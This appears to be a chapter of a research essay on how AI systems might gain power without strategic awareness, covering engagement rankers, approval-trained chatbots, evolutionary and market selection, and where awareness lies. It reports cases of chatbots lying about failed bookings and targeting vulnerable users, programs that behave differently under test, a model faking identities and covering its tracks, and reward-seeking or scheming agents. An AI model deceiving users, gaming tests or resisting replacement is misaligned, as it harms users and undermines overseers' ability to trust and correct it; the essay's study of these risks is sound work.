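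The effect of ranking on what people write is harder to measure. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts picked by Twitter's engagement ranking than after reading a chronological feed. It also notes that a ranker may encourage people to write more divisive posts, which would affect everyone on the platform. Experiments that change the feeds of a few participants miss this effect, because those participants still see posts by people who write for the ranker.

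The evidence therefore supports modest effects on real people, which probably vary between platforms. It doesn't show that any platform kept a ranker because it changed people, as in the case of N. The ranked feed on X raised engagement and shifted opinions, but the shift in opinions may not have contributed to the engagement. Platforms could investigate this by checking their own records of long A/B tests to see whether the users whose interests changed most also accounted for most of the later rise in clicks.

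### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can respond to what a person has just told it, so it has more scope to influence individuals than a feed does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started mainly with a small Meta model that already had safety training.

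In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users and to behave normally with nearly everyone else. In a simplified case where users approve only of the kind of advice they prefer, giving everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of them, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets approval from 2%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give each the advice it prefers and get approval from all users.

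The chatbot identified the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character, such as being gullible or dependent on it. It could also learn to target them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, as long as something distinguished them from other users. A learned association between a cue and a response could explain this, as it could explain a mouse's habit of picking up keys.

The chatbot may also have understood more than that. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. But Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Training seems to have distorted this reasoning, since the chatbot sometimes misread a user's situation in order to justify the reply that had earned approval.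 Unlike the news recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a language model has the knowledge to represent what manipulation does to someone, but it remains unclear whether that knowledge guided the chatbot's behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. All the users were simulated, though, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot won approval without gaining lasting control over anyone.

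OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

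Users' attachment to GPT-4o later helped keep it available. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

GPT-4o therefore gained about six months of continued operation, a small amount of power in Carlsmith's sense, without needing a plan. Its users had become attached to it in ordinary conversations before OpenAI tried to remove it. Training on approval may have encouraged this attachment, but users also had practical reasons to object to its removal, such as preferring its writing style or having built their work around it.

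A model could pass every shutdown test in the previous section and still be hard for its owner to retire, because its users would resist.

### Who gains the power

Both GPT-4o and policy N stayed in use because of their effects on people. N was selected for those effects, since the engineers kept whichever version got more clicks. Competition between firms adds further selection if it rewards the same traits. But neither system could do much with what it had gained. N can use its users' taste for gossip only to get them to click on gossip.

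The owner can do more, such as selling the extra attention to advertisers or having engineers change the weights to promote something else. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects they found depend on the preferences of X's owner. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences may not fully explain the effects. A company could also benefit from these effects without having foreseen them.

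Some of the influence goes to people outside the company. In the X experiment, conservative activists gained followers. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one ended up with a higher share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, by 9 percentage points, than those who didn't switch. If X abandoned its ranker, the activists would keep this audience until people unfollowed them.

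Polarising users may benefit nobody. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, it earned about as much as the crude alternative. If the same were true of a real platform, its users would become more extreme and the company would be hardly any better off.

### Whether this is power-seeking at all

A sceptic can say that these systems are just popular. If people protest against the closure of a café, nobody concludes that the café was seeking power. Any successful product stays in use because people like it, and many products change people's tastes. On this view, "behaviour that reliably leads to more power" is too broad a definition to be informative.

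This is a fair criticism of the GPT-4o case if its users simply found it more useful than its replacement. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test can separate these cases. A café whose food suits its customers would survive even if eating there didn't change their tastes, whereas N survives only because it changes what people like. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users did well by finding people it could exploit.

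A stronger objection is that easier clicks aren't power, because they may not widen what the system can bring about. A person who develops a strong taste for gossip is easier to please with gossip but may be harder to interest in anything else. A ranker that got more clicks by narrowing its users' interests could lose power by Turner's measure, because it would do worse under most other rewards.

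Someone who trusts a chatbot may take its advice about money, health and politics as well as the subject they first asked about. If approval training produces that sort of trust, the chatbot gains influence it could use for many purposes, even if it has no internal representation of those purposes.

Researchers could test for this kind of influence directly by having both M and N recommend something unrelated to either policy, such as a gardening course, after the twelve weeks. If N's users signed up no more often than M's, N had gained little beyond clicks. Researchers could test a chatbot by comparing how often long-standing and new users accept harmless suggestions on subjects they have never discussed with it. They would need to randomly assign people to use the chatbot for months or not at all, since people who already trust chatbots are more likely to keep using them.

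## Judging evolution and market selection among AI systems

A platform that compares two rankers and keeps the one that gets more clicks is selecting between variants. When thousands of AI products compete for customers, selection works across an industry, and some researchers expect it to favour products that gather influence or are hard to remove. If they are right, AI systems could gain a great deal of power without planning to and without any company intending it. The case rests partly on programs that have evolved inside computers and partly on arguments about how competing firms will use AI.

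### How fast a small advantage spreads

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. He expects them to differ in their goals and abilities. He expects new ones to resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. He also expects some to attract more users than others.

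The *replicator rule* gives the speed at which a variant spreads. Suppose the variant makes up a share p of the population and multiplies by f each month, while its rivals multiply by g. Its share next month is then

pf / (pf + (1 − p)g).

It is easier to follow the variant's odds, meaning its share divided by its rivals' share, because the odds grow by the same factor, f/g, every month. A variant with 1% of the population has odds of 1/99. It reaches half the population when its odds reach 1, so the number of months t must satisfy (f/g)^t = 99, which gives

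t = ln 99 / ln(f/g).

If the odds grow 5% a month, this takes about 94 months. If they grow 20% a month, it takes about 25.

| Month | Share if the odds grow 5% a month | Share if the odds grow 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 3.2% | 44.5% |
| 48 | 9.5% | 98.5% |
| 94 | 49.8% | over 99.9% |

With the smaller advantage, the variant still has less than a tenth of the population after four years, so people could easily overlook it.

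A variant can also increase its share by declining more slowly than its rivals. Suppose two AI assistants have stopped winning new customers. One has 99,000 customers and loses 10% of them each month. The other has 1,000 and loses only 5.5%, because it is harder to replace. The ratio of the second assistant's customers to the first's grows by a factor of 0.945/0.9 = 1.05 each month, so after about 94 months each has half the market and about five customers.

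Selection favours power only where power helps a system spread or last, so a system's growing share doesn't show that it has gained power.

### Programs that evolved inside computers

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program and ran it in Tierra, a simulated computer he had built for the purpose. The copies competed for processor time and memory, and random mutations changed some of their instructions. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, the programs diversified, and some became parasites. These were shorter programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead.

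The parasites gained processor time and memory, which would count as power for a larger system. This involved no foresight. Mutation happened to delete some code, and the shortened programs spread because they had less to copy. But they could do less than their ancestors, since a parasite could not reproduce without a host nearby.

Avida, a later system of the same kind, also rewards its programs for doing simple logic calculations. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from 26 types, and programs compete for memory and processor time. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls this an instance of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation of it, because the programs actually vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates.

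Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop a population of programs from evolving faster replication. He ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population kept speeding up anyway, because some mutants stopped replicating when they received the test's inputs, then copied themselves quickly once back in the population. They survived a deliberate attempt to remove them. A program can do this with only an instruction that responds to certain numbers, without representing a test or an experimenter. The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes requested from researchers, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

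Ray started with a replicator he had written himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers at Google and the University of Chicago started with random programs that could not replicate. The programs interacted and rewrote one another, and the researchers set no goal and did not score the programs. Programs that copied themselves still tended to arise, even when the researchers added no random mutations, and they spread through the population. This too happened without foresight, although people had chosen the programming languages and the rules by which programs met.

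All these programs ran in closed experiments, and what they gained had no value outside them. They also copied themselves, whereas a person or a company usually decides whether to make another copy of a commercial AI model. Much of the argument about AI is over how much this difference matters.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks's argument runs as follows:

1. Companies, armies and individuals adapt AI agents to their own purposes, so many different agents exist.
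2. Agents that do well spread, because more people adopt them and rivals imitate them.
3. Competition pushes organisations to give their agents more authority and, after months without a visible mistake, to stop checking them.
4. Agents with weaker constraints tend to do better. An agent with orders not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to one that must never break it, and some others besides.
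5. Agents that are difficult to switch off outlast those that are easy to switch off.
6. Once AI systems do the work of building new ones, generations become very short and people have less say over which traits spread.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be *selfish*, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. The word implies no intention. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal, the fluke's next host, will eat it.

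The first five steps don't require the agents to have strategic awareness. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so embedded in daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. The second is more likely to survive, and it could have become embedded by accident. Elsewhere in his story, agents persuade their overseers that an off switch is a liability. Those agents do plan, so that part belongs to the better-known argument about systems that understand power.

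The fourth step does not always hold, because extra options help only if using them is profitable. Hendrycks himself adds the condition that the fines must not exceed the profits. Where regulators catch most offenders, a firm whose agent never breaks the law may outlast its competitors.

One of Hendrycks's examples is also evidence against the fifth step. Microsoft once stopped users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it. By his argument the browser should have lasted, but it became slow and insecure, people moved to Chrome, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Being hard to remove gave Internet Explorer a few more years but didn't make up for being worse than its competitors.

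The argument also uses "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, since this reduces human control. People would lose some control, but the AI would gain nothing unless the new systems resembled it or kept it in use.

### Firms and states that need fewer people

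Competition could also shift power towards AI systems through the firms that use them. In a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies without it fall behind, so almost all of them adopt it. The most automated companies deal with one another faster than human-run firms can, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One of them develops a version of the software that can write software, and this version improves the management tools. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the workers.

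The companies keep selling people cheap goods, so courts and regulators can't easily show that they cause harm. They trade in digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or only appease it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The web of companies eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

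Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. In the bank version, some countries regulate loosely and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure removes whichever slow, human-run part remains. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different moments and someone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still arrives. If he is right, fixing or closing one company would do little to change the outcome.

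These stories depend on more than competition. A fully automated company that did what its owners wanted could be just as efficient as the others, and its profits would go to people. For the web to turn against human interests, owners must lose the ability to direct their companies. Critch argues that they would lose it because the software's real objectives are large networks of numbers, tuned early in the boom for productive business. That may turn out to be true of such software, but it depends on how well people can control AI, not only on competition.

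*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on any AI system seeking power. It starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money because their work is useful, and what they buy steers what firms produce.

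The rest of the argument follows if AI removes that need. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, and firms produce more for whoever holds the money. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has one less reason to keep its citizens content, and needs fewer of them as soldiers or officials. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies enriched by automation can pay for political influence, which people with less money and a weaker vote can do little to counter. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually lose all ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

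The paper distinguishes this from a milder outcome in which people stay rich but lose their share of economic decisions. That outcome would be easy to miss, because output and living standards could both be rising.

The power that people lose could go to a few owners of AI companies, in which case the AI systems are tools and have gained little. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves, because no one could supervise so much fast and complicated work. An AI system that decides where a company invests has power in Carlsmith's sense, even if managers handed it over and the system has no representation of what controlling a company makes possible. Whether it keeps that power depends on whether the managers can take it back.

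Two assumptions affect how soon this could happen. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stalled while firms and states still needed people for important work, people would keep the influence this gives them. The argument also depends on automated firms pulling ahead quickly. If removing human oversight raised the ratio of a firm's market share to its rivals' combined share by 5% a year, the firm would take 94 years to grow from 1% of the market to half under the replicator rule. In practice, removing oversight could spread much faster, because rivals can copy a successful firm's methods well before they lose their customers to it.

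### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The conditions therefore don't determine which traits will spread. That depends on what does the selecting, and foresighted people can select for the opposite of what selection in the wild favors.

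Biologists usually treat a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and when to release it. It didn't come from GPT-4 competing with other language models and leaving altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich don't take this to mean that AI is safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing.

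Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich are right that it matters a great deal for his prediction, because his evidence that evolution produces selfishness comes from flukes, lions and cuckoos, which were not selectively bred.

But a breeder can control copying without knowing what else comes with the trait he wants. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for one form of this, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich also discuss it, and mention potato varieties that became poisonous under breeders who knew nothing about the genes involved. The engineers who kept policy N, the gossip-heavy feed ranker, were in the same position, because they controlled every copy but looked only at clicks.

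Much of the market probably selects in this way. A firm that renews its contract for an AI assistant may be thinking about price and quality, and the price may look good partly because switching would take three months. The firm renews deliberately, but if enough firms reason like this, assistants will become hard to replace without anyone having chosen that result.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry raised a different difficulty in a 2026 *PNAS* paper. Farmers select animals for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the farmer can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people keep control because they have more of it. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades and now play far better than any grandmaster, yet are no harder to control. That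 is a fair answer to the view that a drive to dominate comes automatically with ability, but it is weaker evidence about general-purpose agents, because a chess program's model covers only the board.

Müller and his co-authors also object that no single breeder is in charge. Many companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and alter them. One company may select for docility, while a downstream platform selects for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, shaped medieval crops and dogs. He thinks such variety makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one dangerous type.

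This works for traits that the selectors disagree about. Dog breeds differ greatly in size and shape, but nearly all of them tolerate people, because nearly every owner wanted that. Buyers of AI want many different things, so the traits to worry about are those that help a product sell to almost any buyer. Usefulness is one such trait, and being hard to replace may be another.

Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers push AI systems to be helpful and cooperative, even sycophantic. But selection for pleasing behaviour can also favour systems that people are reluctant to give up, as many ChatGPT users were with GPT-4o.

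### Who controls the copying, and who foresees the harm

Like breeders, developers can hold back a trait that helps its carriers spread if they recognise it often enough. Suppose the ratio of copies with a harmful trait to copies without it grows by 5% a month. If developers find and withdraw 5% of the copies with the trait each month, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the trait slowly declines. If the ratio grew by 20% a month, they would have to withdraw about 17% of those copies every month.

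*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) explains why developers might not recognise the trait. Complex AI systems have to be judged by what they do, as breeders judge animals, and such testing can miss rare disasters. If an agent resists replacement on one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching it even once. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will resist about ten times a day.

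Deception would make testing harder still, but Boudry and Friederich consider that argument circular. A system that hides its selfishness to pass a test is already selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They say a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers reacting. Ofria's programs avoided this circularity in a simple case, because they had no hidden motive and the test favoured the ones that happened to stop during it. A developer who discards every model that misbehaves in testing might likewise favour models that respond differently to tests. Boudry would reply that developers notice this and change the tests, as Ofria could.

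People may not keep control over how AI systems are copied. Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, competing for computing power and money, evolution could make them dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which language models broke into other machines and copied themselves there. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities. For evolution to take over, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences, and keep running long enough for some kinds to outnumber others.

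Their remedy, according to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under complete and centralised human control. In another response in the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't apply the distinction between controlled breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

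People also run the companies that breed these systems, and they can anticipate problems. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as evidence that competition and safety can go together. Airlines compete for passengers, who care about crashes, and flying has become far safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the resulting costs helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, under strict regulation.

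The outcome in these examples depends on who suffers the harm. A passenger who picks a careless airline risks her own life, and she can read about its accidents. In Critch's story, customers get cheap goods, and the damage falls on everyone years later. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a company that replaces its staff keeps the savings, while the loss of workers' influence is spread over a whole country. Every manager could foresee the result and still automate, because a company that held back alone would lose its customers without preventing the harm. Foresight helps here only if people can act on it together, through laws or agreements, as they eventually did with aircraft.

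Boudry and Friederich concede that this would be harder for AI than for aircraft or reactors. AI has many more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand its workings much less well. They answer that wide use also brings many tests and many kinds of pressure from people, none of which obviously rewards a drive to dominate. This is a convincing reply to worries about drives, but it does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require AI systems to have any.

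### What the market has favoured so far

Boudry's best evidence for domestication is that AI companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behaviour. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given companies an incentive to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. One would expect this if customers punish companies for unreliable AI. However, the scores may overstate how aligned the models are if developers have in effect selected for doing well on the tests.

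Selection has both spread and suppressed "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that unrelated models, including one from Meta, would take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread between companies because people found it interesting to write about, and no chatbot had to aim to spread it. But companies now adjust their public models to suppress it, and it gained no resources or authority.

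Some developers have begun to automate the breeding of AI agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. It picks one, has a language model produce an altered version, and tests that version on coding problems. Agents that do well are more likely to be picked for further alteration. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards open evolution. Boudry objects that people chose the coding problems and that no agent reproduces by itself. He is right that people control the process, but the problems test whether code works, so an agent could also pass on habits that no one was measuring.

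None of this shows whether products that are hard to remove are gaining on those that are easy to remove. Researchers could find out with the *Price equation*, which Hendrycks mentions as the general mathematical description of how a trait changes over time:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is a product's score on the trait, w is the factor by which its number of customers grows or shrinks, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection and is large if products with more of the trait spread faster. The second term measures how the products themselves change between versions, where Δz is the change in each product's score.

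Suppose assistants X and Y have 100 customers each. A customer needs 2 days to replace X and 10 days to replace Y, so the average replacement time is 6 days. After a year, X still has 80 customers and Y has 96. Y's larger share of the market raises the average to about 6.4 days, so selection has favoured the assistant that is harder to replace. Now suppose a new law makes both companies simplify the process in their next version, saving a day for each assistant. The average falls to about 5.4 days, because redesign has outweighed selection. Hendrycks's argument depends on selection outweighing redesign over many years, while the breeding objection depends on redesign keeping up.

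The covariance alone wouldn't prove that customers stayed with Y because leaving was hard. Y might be better, and a better assistant may take longer to replace because firms rely on it for more of their work. Y's maker could check by giving a random half of its customers a free tool that moves everything to X in an afternoon. If 96% of that half still stayed, customers were staying because Y was better.

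## Finding where the awareness lies: the system, its training or the people around it

Assistant Y, which takes ten days to replace, may have become hard to replace by accident. But suppose a manager at its maker noticed that customers stay because leaving is a nuisance, and told the engineers to make leaving harder. Y would still have no model of why its customers stay, but the manager would have one and be using it to plan. The same gain in power can involve awareness in one place, in several or in none.

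### Four places to look

Awareness of power could lie in:

1. the trained system, such as an assistant or a feed ranker;
2. the training algorithm that adjusts it;
3. a person or another AI that directs the search, by choosing tasks and rewards and deciding which version to keep;
4. the firm or state that puts the result to use.

Sometimes there is strong evidence of awareness in the trained system. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute of Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It is hard to see how a system could do all this without some way of predicting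 what people will believe.

Training algorithms are a harder case, because they can adapt without predicting anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent if they include its training, but generally don't count the finished policy, which no longer changes. Turner and Tadepalli also attributed retargetability to training, not to the policy it produces.

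A system can pass this test without strategic awareness. If the trip to the far room became safe, the robot vacuum cleaner would go there after retraining, but only because those trips now scored well.

The result also depends on how one divides a system into parts. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. If a diagram shows only the critic as an agent, the critic's only goal appears to be accurate prediction, so no part of the system appears to be trying to change its surroundings. If the diagram treats the two as one unit, that unit is trying to get reward by changing its surroundings.

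### What training selects for

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the *behavioral selection model*, which treats an AI's motivations as variants that compete for influence over its behaviour. A motivation leads to actions that earn reward, and the reward affects which patterns training strengthens and which model the company deploys. Motivations that cause the AI to be selected therefore end up controlling what the deployed AI does. The training algorithm and the people running it don't need to understand why the selected actions worked.

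"Influence" here means influence over the AI's own behaviour. A motivation could completely control how a robot vacuum cleaner behaves and still have almost no effect on the world. That influence brings power only if people put the AI in charge of something or the AI takes control of something itself.

Suppose a coding agent has to pass an automated test that contains a mistake and expects the wrong answer for one input. The agent adds a line of code that returns the wrong answer for that input, and gets full marks. It might have done this for any of three reasons:

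- It has a collection of habits, one of which is to add exceptions for inputs that fail.
- It worked out that the scorer only runs the tests, and it wants a high score.
- It wants to control the company's computers one day, and expects the company to deploy it if it scores well.

Redwood Research calls the first kind of system a *kludge*, the second a *fitness-seeker* and the third a *schemer*. All three write the same code and get the same score, so the score does not lead training to favor any of them.

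Other factors must then determine which kind emerges. Redwood Research suggests that training might reinforce a single goal more often than a collection of habits, because the goal applies in every situation. A schemer also needs the extra reasoning that it should seek a high score only as long as this serves its real goal. If that reasoning never makes a difference in training, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. These are theoretical arguments, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

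In this model, a kludge is the clearest route to power-seeking without awareness, because it can win the competition without representing reward, selection or power. Redwood Research leaves rote habits such as hard-coding test answers out of its analysis, partly because it suspects they are less dangerous, since they involve less ambition and depend more on the AI staying in familiar circumstances.

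### Systems that aim to be selected

A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that comes just before selection in the chain of causes. The best-known type is a *reward-seeker*, which wants a high score on its current task. An *influence-seeker* wants to be the AI that people deploy, and will give up reward if necessary. These systems can't be wholly unaware, since a system can't aim at a high score without representing scores and what leads to them. How much they must predict differs a good deal:

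| Kind of system | What it aims at | What it needs to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | No overall aim | Nothing beyond what its habits cover |
| Reward-seeker | A high score on the current task | How its work will be scored |
| Influence-seeker | Being the AI that people deploy | What developers will notice and how they will react |
| Schemer | Something it could do with its influence later | All of this, and what lasting power would make possible |

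OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had an elaborate but mistaken theory of how a scorer would check their work, as one would expect of reward-seekers. An influence-seeker comes closer to strategic awareness, because it has to plan for the possibility that people will withdraw it.

Developers could try to tell these types apart with what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. They offer the AI full control over its own training in an isolated container and tell it the truth about the offer. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline, to keep its motives hidden. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, which it may have little reason to do.

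Training against whatever honest tests reveal may leave only the systems that pass them, as with Ofria's test for fast replicators. Selection would then have made the AI more aware, although the developers were trying to remove a fault.

Many training algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, which could have a similar effect. Suppose action A always earns 1 point, which is enough to reach the limit, while action B earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. A reward-seeker chooses B, which earns 5 points on average. But training strengthens A by the maximum amount every time and B only half the time, so a pattern that chooses A spreads faster. That could favour influence-seekers, though Redwood Research notes that training might just as well produce a reward-seeker that cares less about very large rewards.

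Awareness can also develop after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might start pursuing an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually large task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared files or memory. It also warns that outsiders could manipulate fitness-seekers. If an AI wants only a high score, anyone who can credibly promise one may be able to recruit it, and the long-term plan would then be the outsider's.

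### A person who supplies the plan

An AI doesn't need even a fitness-seeker's limited awareness if a person does the planning. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is extremely good at breaking into computers, influencing public opinion and analysing other states, but that never sets its own goals or considers what power would bring. Officers choose which governments to infiltrate, decide when to act, conceal the system's activity, and run more copies as their reach grows. Everyone outside the agency could permanently lose control over their future. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked in a similar way on a much smaller scale, with its builders supplying the strategy.

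An obvious objection is that the officers and the AI together form a single system with all the properties Carlsmith worries about. The AI supplies the advanced capability, and the officers supply the planning and strategic awareness. On this view, the example puts the awareness in the officers rather than the AI, but does not show that catastrophe is possible without it.

One reply is that preventing human misuse is a different problem. Governments already have laws, police and access controls for people who misuse dangerous tools, whereas preventing an AI from developing dangerous goals of its own is an unsolved technical problem. This is the best of the three replies, but these institutions are much less useful if the person directing the AI also commands the police, and access controls stop working once someone publishes a model's weights.

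Another reply is that people who direct an AI are easier to detect, because they have to send it instructions, move resources and coordinate with one another. That depends on the case, since one person instructing a model on a private computer may leave few traces that others can see, and OpenAI's agents left a long trail of messages without any human directing them.

The last reply is that human attention limits how many systems one person can direct. If each copy needs one strategic decision a day, and each decision takes 15 minutes, one officer working eight hours can direct 32 copies. Directing 3,200 would take 100 officers, any of whom might reveal the operation. The agency could avoid this limit by having an AI make the decisions, but that AI would need the planning and awareness that the example was meant to exclude.

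These replies show that it matters in practice where the awareness lies. They don't answer the objection, because the combined system is still aware. The example is also a weak case of AI power. The AI's copies gain access to computers, but the officers decide what to do with that access, and without them the copies would have no further plans. Such a system may also be hard to build, since an AI that is very good at influencing people probably has to predict how they will respond.

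### Whether a company can be aware

In the agency example, the officers know what they are doing. An organisation that gains power without any of its members intending it to is a less clear case.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He argues that economists need to treat firms as agents to explain what firms do, and that this is a provisional reason to think firms really are agents. The argument doesn't cover a random crowd of pedestrians, or even workers who go on strike together.

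A decision procedure can give a company a plan that none of its members supports. Suppose a board of three directors is considering whether to make its AI assistant harder to replace. The board votes separately on three questions, and its rules require it to go ahead if all three get a majority:

| Director | Would the change lock customers in? | Would that let us raise prices? | Is it legal? | Would this director go ahead? |
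|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The company goes ahead with the plan, although every director would have rejected it. Its minutes now record a prediction that locking customers in will allow it to raise prices, and the company bases its decision on that prediction. The company is therefore choosing with a model of what this particular power would bring.

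The philosopher Manuel Velasquez would disagree. According to Fourie, he holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that a group has beliefs and intentions only in an "as-if" sense. But Kenton and colleagues' test gives a useful answer without settling that dispute. If the board learned that a regulator was about to cap the company's prices, the second vote would fail and the company would drop the plan, so its decision depends on what it expects lock-in to bring.

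In another company, engineers keep policy N because it gets more clicks, and a sales team sells the extra attention without asking where it came from. Nobody there predicts that changing people's tastes will make the company more influential. An economist who assumes that firms maximise profit would predict both companies' behaviour equally well. Market selection makes the companies even harder to tell apart, because unprofitable ones close and the survivors look like planners whether or not they plan.

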